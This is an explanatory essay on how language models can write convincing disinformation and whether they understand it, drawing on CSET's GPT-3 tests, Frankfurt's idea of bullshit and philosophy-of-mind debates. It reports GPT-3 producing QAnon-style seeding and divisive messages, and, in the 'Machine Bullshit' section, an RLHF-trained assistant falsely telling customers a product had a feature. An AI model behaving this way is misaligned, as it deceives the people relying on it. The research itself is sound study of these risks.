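# How language models can produce disinformation without understanding it, and what that means for misuse risk

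## What does it mean to produce disinformation without understanding it?

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads in order to deceive. *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) gives Operation Bodyguard as a standard example. Before the D-Day landings, the Allies sent fake radio transmissions and wrote fraudulent military reports, which convinced the Germans that a large force in East Anglia would attack Calais rather than Normandy. Forgeries like these used to need a human writer, who normally understood what the words meant. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a fluent false news story on request, and researchers disagree about whether they understand any of it. Some people already use them for disinformation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's maker, Anthropic,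 lists influence operations among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Disinformation and its relatives

Misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning to deceive anyone, as when someone forwards a bogus cure to a sick friend in good faith. The European Commission distinguishes misinformation from disinformation in much the same way, but its definition of disinformation also includes false or misleading content that people spread for economic or political gain. This covers a site owner who publishes invented stories for the advertising money and does not much care whether readers believe them.

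Propaganda, a looser term, is communication that promotes a cause, a party or a government. It can be true, false or a mixture of both. Fallis lists government propaganda among the typical forms of disinformation, but the label fits only the propaganda that misleads.

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Pamment (2020), in *The EU's Role in Fighting Disinformation*, reserves the term for coordinated efforts that serve an adversary's objectives, and points out that true information can serve them too. For example, an operator may time a leak for the week of a vote or quote a real remark out of context. An influence operation therefore does not have to include false statements, and a lone hoaxer can spread disinformation without being part of one.

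### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Software uses these probabilities to produce sentences one piece at a time. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, then adjust it further in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main post-training methods as further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Post-training shapes how a model answers, its tone and which requests it refuses.

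Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that encode a model's knowledge and skills. A model's tendency to refuse to write a false story and its ability to write one are therefore both properties of the same weights. Companies do add separate safety filters to their products, but the model's own refusals don't come from such a filter.

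### Does disinformation need someone who intends to deceive?

The usual definition of disinformation requires intent. Fallis quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who defines it as false content that a source purposefully conveys to mislead, and the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which also requires the falsehood to be deliberate. If a language model has no intentions, it is not obvious that anything it writes can qualify as disinformation.

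Years before chatbots made the question pressing, Fallis argued that requiring an intention to mislead makes the definition of disinformation too narrow. In his analysis, disinformation represents the world as being a certain way, is likely to create false beliefs (whether or not it succeeds on a given occasion), and misleads for a reason other than accident. That reason can be an intention to mislead, but it can also be something else, such as a benefit to the source. Squirrels and some birds give false alarm calls that scare others away from food, which the caller then eats. The caller presumably doesn't intend to create a false belief, but the benefit it gets from the deception keeps the behaviour going. Fallis sees a human counterpart in conspiracy theories. Many people who spread them sincerely believe them, but the false claims keep coming because certain websites and media outlets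 attract an audience by promoting them.

Fallis concludes from such cases that disinformation is "misleading information that has the function of misleading someone". A thing can get a function by design, as a chair does, or because its effects sustain it, as a heart does. A lie has the function of misleading because the liar designed it to, while a profitable conspiracy theory has that function because somebody systematically benefits when people believe it.

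A campaign worker asks a model for a short local news report saying that flooding has closed a polling station, which is in fact open, and posts it where the other side's voters will read it. On the intention definition this is disinformation, because the worker means to deceive, even though no one else involved in producing the text does. Fallis discusses a similar case in which a press secretary innocently passes on a falsehood for a boss who intends to mislead, and concludes that the boss's intention is enough. The report is also disinformation on the function account, since the worker obtained it to mislead voters.

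A press secretary may simply repeat what the boss has said, whereas the model makes things up. The worker typed a single line, and the model added the depth of the water and a quotation from an official who does not exist. Nobody specifically intended those details, but the worker adopted them by posting the report, and they help the report mislead readers, so they fit both definitions fairly easily. In the central case of misuse, we therefore don't need to settle whether the model itself intends anything.

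The definitions can give different answers when no prompter is trying to deceive. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) treats errors like this as a distinct form of misinformation, on the ground that existing research explains falsehood through human bias, motive or deceit, and none of these produced the error. It would not be disinformation under either the intention definition or Fallis's, unless someone was systematically profiting from it. But suppose an automated website publishes whatever draws the most clicks, false stories draw more than true ones, and the owner has never asked for a falsehood. Nobody intends to mislead, but the false stories arguably have the function of misleading, because income from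 readers who believe them keeps the site publishing more. The Commission's clause about economic gain also suggests that they are disinformation.

Simion and Kelp (2026), in *On Conceptual Disinformation*, hold that disinformation requires neither the intention nor the function to mislead. Their examples are conspiracy theorists who believe what they say and black-box AI, whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami (2026) try to combine Fallis's account with Simion's. The dispute is unresolved, but it is more about machines that mislead without anyone intending it than about people who use machines to mislead.

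On Fallis's account, whether a text is disinformation depends on its history and audience as well as its wording. A satirical story from the *Onion* would become disinformation if its editors began seriously to defend it as true. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Vykopal, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten models, all now several generations old, wrote 1,200 news articles on 20 disinformation narratives about subjects such as Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Human annotators read 840 of the articles and found that two of the models rarely disagreed with the false narrative and could support it with new arguments. The articles were unlikely to mislead the annotators, who knew what they were reading, but the same articles on a fake news site would be disinformation. Laboratory experiments like this one measure generation capability, which is how well a model can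 produce a given kind of text, judged by the text alone.

### Three senses of "understanding"

To say that a model writes such things "without understanding" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

Functional comprehension is the ability to use content correctly by answering questions about it, applying it and spotting errors in it. A model has some functional comprehension of the polling-station report if it can identify which station the report concerns, or detect that the flood contradicts an earlier sentence about a drought. Researchers can test for these abilities directly. Lin recommends describing what models can do in functional terms, and warns against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. Fluency doesn't guarantee functional comprehension either. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) separates mastery of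 linguistic rules and patterns from the ability to use language to do things in the world. It describes GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as remarkably good at the first but struggling with the second.

Referential understanding is the connection between words and both the things and events they are about and what a speaker means by them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) contrasts referential grounding, a link between a model's states or outputs and things outside the model, with relational grounding, which is how words or internal representations relate to one another. A model could in principle learn how "polling station" relates to "vote", "queue" and "ballot box" without anything in it being connected to the school hall where people are voting. Researchers disagree about whether current models have only relational grounding. In a 2022 survey that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)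 cites, about half of language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Grasp of significance means appreciating what a text would do in the world and why that matters. For the polling-station report, it means appreciating that some people who would have voted will stay at home, and that this wrongs them. It is the hardest of these to test, because a model can write a good paragraph about the evils of voter suppression, but the paragraph is direct evidence only of functional comprehension. A similar difficulty arises in research on moral competence, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the capacity to identify morally relevant considerations and judge them appropriately. That overview concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term also requires motivation,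 responsibility and concern for others.

A human writer can have functional comprehension of a text without grasping its significance. In 2020, more than twenty freelance journalists learned that Peace Data, a supposed non-profit news site that had been paying them for articles, was a front for Russia's Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that had also run operations during the 2016 US election. Laura Walters, one of the freelancers, co-wrote an account of the episode, *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020). She knew the subject well enough to mention Russian interference in the 2016 election in the article she sold to Peace Data, an irony she later acknowledged in Reuters' *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign*.

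The comparison with a language model has limits. The freelancers' articles were not necessarily false; Wanless and Walters call the writers camouflage, meant to make the site look genuine. The writers also lacked a fact about their client, and when they learned it, they immediately understood what their work had been for. If a model fails to grasp the significance of what it writes, the failure may go deeper than a missing fact, and telling it who is paying might change nothing. Still, Peace Data got usable copy from people who did not know what purpose it served, so that arrangement is not unique to machines.

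### The claim about models and the claim about risk

The argument about misuse is that language models can generate harmful text without understanding it, so we should judge how dangerous a model is by what it can generate, not by what it understands.

The claim that models can produce disinformation without comprehending it is most plausible if "comprehending" means grasping the content's significance. It is much less plausible if the word means functional comprehension, the ability to use the content correctly, at least for long or elaborate falsehoods. A convincing false article has to keep its names and dates consistent and answer the objections a reader is likely to raise, and a writer without functional comprehension would soon make mistakes.

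The claim about risk does not depend on the claim about models, although the "therefore" suggests that it does. If a current model understood the polling-station report in every sense, voters who believed the report would still stay at home, and in the same numbers as if the model had understood nothing. Anyone estimating the damage would want to know how convincing the report is and how easily the worker can get a hundred more like it. Research on deception by AI systems offers a partial precedent. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its causal effects on the receiver and avoids attributing an intention to the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a broad behavioural definition as useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model produced a given output. However, both works are about how to define deception, and leaving mental states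 out of a definition does not show that understanding has no effect on the amount of harm.

Understanding might affect misuse risk, in which case the claim about risk could be false even if the claim about models were true. A model that can tell a request is harmful may refuse it, and one that understands its subject better may write a better lie. The harm also depends on more than the text. Pamment sets out five things to examine in any suspected case: the actor, the behaviour, the content, the degree of spread and the effect. A model's ability to generate text bears most directly on content. Peace Data had competent content from professional writers, but hardly anyone read it. About 14,000 people followed the accounts linked to the operation, and of the 323 articles for which Wanless and Walters had figures, 96 per cent drew fewer than a hundred shares. For an operation like that, a model's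 uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with it than with other available means, could be small however well it writes, because the operation already had competent writers.

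## How can a model write convincing falsehoods without grasping them?

A language model writes a false story the same way it writes a true one, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. No step in that process checks whether the story is true.

### From a prompt to a story

Suppose someone types a headline and wants a language model to write the article. Software cuts the headline into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The network turns each number into a long row of values and passes the rows through many layers. In each layer, the row for one token takes in information from the tokens before it, so by the last layer the row for the latest word in the article also reflects the headline far above it.

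The network uses that last row to compute a probability for every token on its list. A program then picks one token, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The network repeats the calculation on the longer text until the article ends.

The probabilities come from training. Developers give the network a passage, look at how much probability it assigned to each token that really came next, and adjust the weights to make that probability a little higher. For a passage of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training tries to minimise

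$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability the network assigns to token $x_t$ based on the tokens before it. The loss $L$ is small when the network assigned high probability to the tokens that actually followed. The loss depends only on the passage and the predictions, not on whether the passage is true, so a hoax counts as much as an encyclopedia article of the same length.

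Truth influences training indirectly. Chemistry textbooks are mostly right, so a network that has learned some chemistry will predict their text better. But training also rewards a network for learning how hoaxes usually go, because that helps it predict hoaxes.

### The same town under two headlines

Take a fictional town, Tarnbeck, whose reservoir is perfectly clean. Two prompts end with the same unfinished sentence: "Tests last week showed that the water was". In one, the sentence stands under a tabloid headline, "POISONED: what the council won't tell you about Tarnbeck reservoir". In the other, it stands under "Fact check: is anything wrong with Tarnbeck's water?" A model might give these probabilities for the next word (the numbers are invented):

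| Next word | After the tabloid headline | After the fact-check heading |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| contaminated | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| safe | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| anything else | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The water is the same in both columns. If the program draws a word at random a hundred times for each column, about 83 of the tabloid stories will report bad water, compared with about 12 of the fact checks. Always choosing the most likely word would make the output more predictable but no more truthful, because every tabloid story would then use the word "unsafe".

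Training produces this pattern because tabloid stories with headlines like that one usually go on to report poison. If the training passage continues with "unsafe", a model with the probabilities in the table incurs a loss of $-\ln 0.62 \approx 0.48$ on that word. A model that favoured "safe" and gave "unsafe" a probability of only 0.05 would incur a loss of about 3.0. Training therefore penalises a model for predicting the true word where the text has a false one.

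Once the model has written "unsafe", it uses that word to predict what comes next. The phrase "according to a leaked report" might have a probability of 0.3 after "unsafe" and 0.01 after "safe". The model could add a worried mother and a council official who declined to comment in the same way. Stories are convincing largely because each detail fits the ones before it, and the model needs no information about Tarnbeck to produce details that fit.

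The example simplifies how models work in practice. On a well-documented subject, a model's weights encode many of the facts, and it may continue a headline about faked moon landings with a debunking. Many products now run a web search and add the results to the prompt. Predicting what a tabloid would print may also require considerable knowledge of tabloids, councils and mothers. Thought experiments like the Chinese room and the octopus explore whether such knowledge could amount to understanding. The example shows only that the procedure can produce a convincing falsehood without any step that checks whether it is true.

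### What post-training changes

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish learning to predict how people use language from a more recent kind of training, in which developers deliberately train models to elicit particular psychological reactions. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the weights so that highly rated answers become more probable. In simplified form, training now tries to maximise

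$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

which is the average rating $r$ of the answers $y$ that the model gives to a prompt $x$. Truth can enter through $r$, but only as far as the raters can recognise it and care about it. A rater who has no idea whether Tarnbeck's water is clean may well prefer the more confident answer. In mathematics and programming, developers can often have a program check the result, and then correctness does count directly. There is no comparable automatic check for most news stories.

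After post-training, a chatbot still produces its answer one token at a time. When it refuses to write the Tarnbeck story, it does so because training has made the opening words of a refusal more probable. If it doesn't refuse, an instruction such as "write this as a tabloid would" shapes the text much as the headline did.

### An early test on disinformation tasks

In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies and Automation*, an early in-depth test of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, on the work of a disinformation campaign. GPT-3, released in 2020, is a useful historical case because it was close to a pure text predictor, from before developers routinely turned such models into chatbots. The CSET researchers described the technology as "autocomplete on steroids", according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous'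 Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*.

The researchers set GPT-3 six tasks:

| Task | What the model had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excelled with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story fitting a given worldview, from a headline or similar prompt | Did well, and more consistently after extra training |
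| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from a new angle | Did reasonably well in a small test |
| Seeding | New narratives that could start a conspiracy theory | Easily copied the style of QAnon; effect on followers unknown |
| Wedging | Messages to members of a particular group, meant to provoke action or deepen divisions | With a human, produced credible messages in minutes, some using stereotypes and racist language |
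| Persuasion | Messages meant to change readers' views | With a human, shifted survey answers on two foreign-policy issues |

The model needed little prompting for the seeding task, which involved QAnon, an American conspiracy movement that grew up around cryptic anonymous posts. The researchers gave GPT-3 five conspiracy tweets, the names of a few states and some hashtags, according to Infosecurity Magazine's (2021) report on their conference talk. The output mentioned Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton, who was not in the prompt. Abedin's name often appears in that kind of writing, so a model that predicts such writing well would be expected to produce her name.

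The experiments also support the point of the Tarnbeck example, that framing steers the text. Neutral headlines gave more varied and less consistent articles, while extreme ones were "a more effective way of controlling the machine," according to the report, as quoted in an interview on CSET's website with Andrew Lohn, one of the researchers. Lohn speculated that GPT-3 might drift towards fiction and get facts wrong when it did not place a prompt in a news context.

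People did much of the work. Micah Musser, another of the researchers, told an audience that the best results came from rapid rounds of feedback between a person and the model, Breaking Defense reported. In an article about a protest near the White House, GPT-3 referred to "Mayor Trump". A human editor caught mistakes like this before the researchers passed the article to colleagues, most of whom struggled to tell whether a person had written it. The report therefore concluded, as quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA", the Internet Research Agency behind Peace Data.

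For the persuasion task, the researchers had GPT-3 write short arguments for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. They showed a selection of these messages to a sample of Americans. *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) gives the sample as 1,171 people, though Infosecurity Magazine gives about 1,700. The messages were at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the time when they matched what the reader already thought.

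In the best-known result, the percentage of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five messages against them, according to CSET's summary. Breaking Defense reports that readers were 50 per cent more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions, and Dunhill gives a figure of 54 per cent. These may be different comparisons, and all of them are relative. Doubling from 10 per cent adds 10 percentage points, while doubling from 30 per cent adds 30. The researchers did not know how long the effect lasted. The survey tested opinions about policy, not belief in false claims, so it is better evidence of GPT-3's ability to argue than of its ability to deceive.

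The researchers did not test the longer articles on volunteers. In a WIRED report that cur.at reposted, Ben Buchanan, who also worked on the study, doubted that GPT-3 could reliably write coherent and persuasive articles much longer than a tweet. Stanford HAI (2024) reports on a later experiment in which American readers found articles by GPT-3 nearly as compelling as real covert propaganda.

### When a tendency to falsehood is little handicap

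GPT-3's output drifted off topic, expressed extreme views and contained factual errors. CSET considered these faults less important in disinformation than in a system meant to inform people, where they are serious. On the QAnon task, Vice quotes the report as saying that a tendency towards provably false statements is "less of an issue" because QAnon is already full of lies. QAnon's founding texts were also vague and inconsistent, so a post with those faults does the movement little damage. The researchers' preliminary conclusion was that systems like GPT-3 seemed "more adept as fabulists than as staid truth-tellers", at least for the least subtle kinds of disinformation.

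Someone spreading a false claim about a reservoir wants that claim to be false and nearly everything around it to be right. If the story also gets the mayor's name wrong, local readers will notice. An editor had to remove "Mayor Trump" because it was a mistake even by a propagandist's standards. Indifference to truth hurts an operation least when its messages are short or when nobody expects them to be coherent. Musser argued that quantity might make up for some weakness, since GPT-3 "might not need to be particularly good" if an operator could produce masses of arguments for one position.

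Later models have overcome most of the limits that CSET found. They write long articles that stay on subject and keep their facts consistent, and they can imitate a newspaper's style. In CSET's test, the researchers' own classifier judged only 52 per cent of GPT-3's attempts at *New York Times* articles to fit the paper's style, and to do better the researchers had to give an older model, GPT-2, extra training. GPT-3 could not use the term "COVID" reliably because its training data came from before the pandemic, whereas a current chatbot can search for the day's news. The experiment Vykopal described, in which models wrote full news articles supporting false narratives, already showed much of this improvement. In 2021 the researchers also thought a large campaign with GPT-3 would be too expensive for individual hackers, though not for powerful states. Now anyone can use better models through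 a website or download the weights of one.

CSET expected this and described its results as a low-end estimate of what such systems could offer. The human editor is therefore the most dated part of the study, because an operator may still want one but no longer needs one to keep a page of text coherent.

### Readers who supply the meaning

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that model-generated text convinces people because of how they understand language. Readers automatically form a rough picture of whoever produced a text, including what that person believes and wants to say, even when the writer is a stranger. They do the same with a model's output, and take it to express the intentions of someone who can answer for it. In the paper's view, no such person exists. A language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine,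 "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the coherence.

One of its examples is a set of questions and answers that other researchers had obtained from GPT-3 about the Wagner group, the Russian mercenary organisation. The model described a long career for the group's commander, Dmitry Utkin, with postings, dates and a seat in the Russian parliament since 2016. Utkin did serve as an officer in Russian military intelligence, but he never sat in parliament. A reader who didn't know this couldn't tell from the wording which part was true.

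The paper also warns that bad actors with "no investment in the truth of the generated text" can get large quantities of seemingly coherent text on any topic, on demand. Its examples include extremist recruitment and services that write students' term papers. A recruiter could make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people by filling a message board with posts that a model wrote in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, even if no single post was especially good.

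This argument depends on fluent text, readers who treat it as somebody's sincere view, and a user who doesn't care whether it is true. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also claims that language models have no understanding, which many researchers dispute, but the recruiter's plan would work just as well with a model that understood every post. CSET showed that factual errors matter less in some disinformation, and the paper adds that the people commissioning it may have no reason to correct them.

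### Is the output "bullshit"?

In *On Bullshit*, an essay of 1986 that became a short book in 2005, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth and distinguishes it from lying. Liars have to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while bullshitters say whatever suits their purpose, whether or not it is true. A student who bluffs through an exam question on an unread book, for example, may get several things right. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's view that the bullshitter "may not deceive us, or even intend to do so" about the facts. Bullshitters do hide that they aren't trying to report the facts.

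The idea seems to fit language models well, and Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* applied it to GPT-3 early on. The best-known version is a 2024 paper by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, which gave the Language Log post its title. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true, from "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also intends to mislead people about what he or she is doing.

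"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say what is true. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that resembles human writing, not to tell the truth. The paper is more tentative about hard bullshit. ChatGPT might qualify if imitating a person who means what they say counts as an intention to mislead, but that depends on disputed theories of mind. The paper also objects to calling a model's errors "hallucinations", because the word suggests that a system which normally perceives the world has had a lapse. A model's false sentences come from the same process as its true ones, as in Tarnbeck.

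One objection is that the argument generalises from one design to all language models. *The BS-Meter* (2024) points out that developers can modify chatbots so that they are not indifferent to truth. It prefers the probabilistic claim that chatbots usually produce bullshit because their training data contain plenty of it and the business arrangements behind them favour those parts of the data. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to applying Frankfurt's category to language models at all. This objection has some force, since a student who bluffs about a book is at fault partly because they could have read it. The argument also infers what a system is like from what it was trained to do, but a training objective that makes no reference to truth can still produce a system whose statements follow the evidence, if following the evidence helps it to predict.

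Whether a model's statements do follow what it has represented as true is something researchers can try to measure. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a Bullshit Index. For each statement they record $p$, the probability that the model gives to the statement's being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question, and $y$, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement in conversation and 0 if it denies it. The index is

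$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}(p, y)|$$

where $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is about 0.99 and the index about 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, the correlation is zero and the index is 1, which means complete indifference. A consistent liar, who denies the first two and asserts the others, has a correlation of about −0.99 and therefore also scores 0.01. The index keeps Frankfurt's distinction, because lying depends on the truth as much as honesty does.

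Their main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, and an assistant, which may or may not have information about that feature, recommends something. The assistants were two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8b told the customer that the product had the feature:

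| What the assistant's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 on its scale of 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training weakened the model's tendency to report the facts more than it confused the model about them. This fits the simplified formula for RLHF, since the reward was the customer's satisfaction and customers could not independently check the feature. It fits less well with the view that language models are indifferent to truth by design, because the assistant's claims followed its information fairly well before this training, and a particular reward weakened the connection. A different reward could presumably strengthen it, as *The BS-Meter* suggests.

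The measurement also has limitations. The "belief" in the index is another output of the model in a different format, and may not reflect a real belief. A correlation can also shrink because nearly all the claims are positive, so part of the rise in the index may come from a tendency to answer yes. The models were small even for 2025, and a careful developer would avoid the reward that was used. Liang and colleagues also counted particular forms of bullshit, such as paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. They used another language model to judge these. When they asked people to label the same kind of material, the people barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was between 0.03 and 0.18), though the judge matched the majority human label in 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

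A more basic limitation of the index for disinformation is that a model that states the opposite of what it represents as true when told to would score close to zero, like any liar, however much harm the text did. In the polling-station report, the campaign worker supplied the central falsehood, and only the added details, such as the depth of the water, look like bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. Other tests by Liang and colleagues are closer to that situation, because they changed whose interests or opinions the model was supposed to serve. When a prompt asked GPT-4o-mini to serve an institution as well as the user, unverified claims rose by 26.1 percentage points. When prompts on political questions added a left- or right-wing viewpoint, the share of Llama-3.3-70b's answers that contained paltering rose from 0 to 19 per cent.

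## Do language models understand what they write?

Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about whether a machine's command of language can amount to understanding. The case that it cannot relies largely on two thought experiments, John Searle's Chinese room and the octopus test, which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed forty years later.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most readers conclude that he didn't eat it, although that isn't in the story, and Schank's programs could draw the same sort of conclusion. Some researchers held that the programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that they did not.

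Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English, which he can. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that people hand in, and they identify each symbol purely by its shape. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. Suppose the rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He still has no idea that the story has a hamburger in it. The argument, in outline, is:

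1. Running a program consists of manipulating symbols according to their shape.
2. A person could do all of this without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

The systems reply holds that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. His answer assumes that no part of him can understand something he doesn't. Defenders of the systems reply can deny that, and say that he now contains a second system whose understanding he does not share. Searle thinks this is absurd because, he says, all the second system knows is that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But that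 assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the system knows more than that.

Searle grants from the start that the Chinese room's answers are perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument as intended to show conclusively that digital computers cannot understand language, now or in the future, so no improvement in a model's writing could count against it. The argument also gives no reason to expect a model to write worse because it lacks understanding. If someone asked the room for the false polling-station report, it would produce one as good as a native speaker could write.

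### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), make an argument that does predict worse output. They start by separating form from meaning. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

that is, a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that someone can use it to evoke. To understand an expression is to work out $i$ from $e$. The intent need not be honest. In the polling-station case, $e$ is the text of the report, and $i$ includes getting the reader to believe that the station has closed. The argument then has three premises:

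1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for anyone to learn the connection.

In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B, the octopus replies with the sort of praise B used to give, and A may well be satisfied, because A reads meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never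 seen a stick or a bear.

Bender and Koller also tried GPT-2 in the octopus's place. One of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also prompted it five times with "Three plus five equals", and it never produced "eight". They thought this sum was beyond any pure language model.

Current chatbots do both tasks easily, but this does not settle the matter, because Bender and Koller restrict their argument to "pure" systems, which learn only by predicting strings. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from computer code paired with tests that specify the correct output. Current chatbots learn from people's ratings and often from images and automatically checked answers, so the second premise is no longer true of them. Anyone who applies the octopus argument to them needs to explain why these extra sources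 are not enough to teach meaning.

The argument is also harder to test than it looks. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no paired examples. They write that if such a system matched the best systems trained on paired examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender could likewise say that any task a text-only model does well doesn't require understanding.

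### Does meaning need contact with the world?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. Many words, such as "justice", are meaningful although they refer to nothing anyone could point at. People can also think about an aphid-sized accordion or a perpetual motion machine. Even words for ordinary objects pose a problem for the premise. We could recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house, without having seen one before. It is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mostly from how the concept behind it relates to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery.

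If a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts, text is a good place to learn meanings, because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement. As evidence, they cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the pattern of which colours are similar to which.

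Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus can't pick out a coconut, which is the gap Bender and Koller point to, but they deny that meaning disappears with it. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. The octopus lacks that part for coconuts, much as people who didn't yet know that water was H₂O lacked part of the concept of water. The relations between concepts are most of what a writer needs for a false news story. A model has to relate a closed polling station to floods, officials and disappointed voters, and it can do this without locating the building.

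Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but argue that reference is easier to get than it seems. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano. Nothing in Luke's head picks out Peano, since his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel. The name still refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody.

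A language model's training text has the same kind of history. GPT-3's claim that the Wagner commander Dmitry Utkin sat in the Russian parliament would then, like Luke's message, be a false statement about a real person. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. It depends on whether a model belongs to the linguistic community in the relevant way. That might require some minimal intention to use words as others do, and they leave open whether models have it.

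Their conclusion is also limited to whether a model's words refer, which they distinguish from whether the model itself refers to anything. It holds even if the model has no access to the history that connects a word to its object. Luke's message refers to Peano although Luke knows almost nothing about him. A model's words could likewise refer even if the model has little referential understanding.

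### Competence without comprehension

In his 2012 Atlantic essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett credits Darwin and Alan Turing with discovering "competence without comprehension". Darwin showed that a process with no understanding could produce intricate organisms. Before Turing, computers were people who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs, Dennett writes in a passage Durusau quotes on a blog. Turing saw that a machine could do the same work in small mechanical steps without knowing what arithmetic is. The squirrel that scares its rivals away with a false alarm call may likewise be deceiving them without comprehension.

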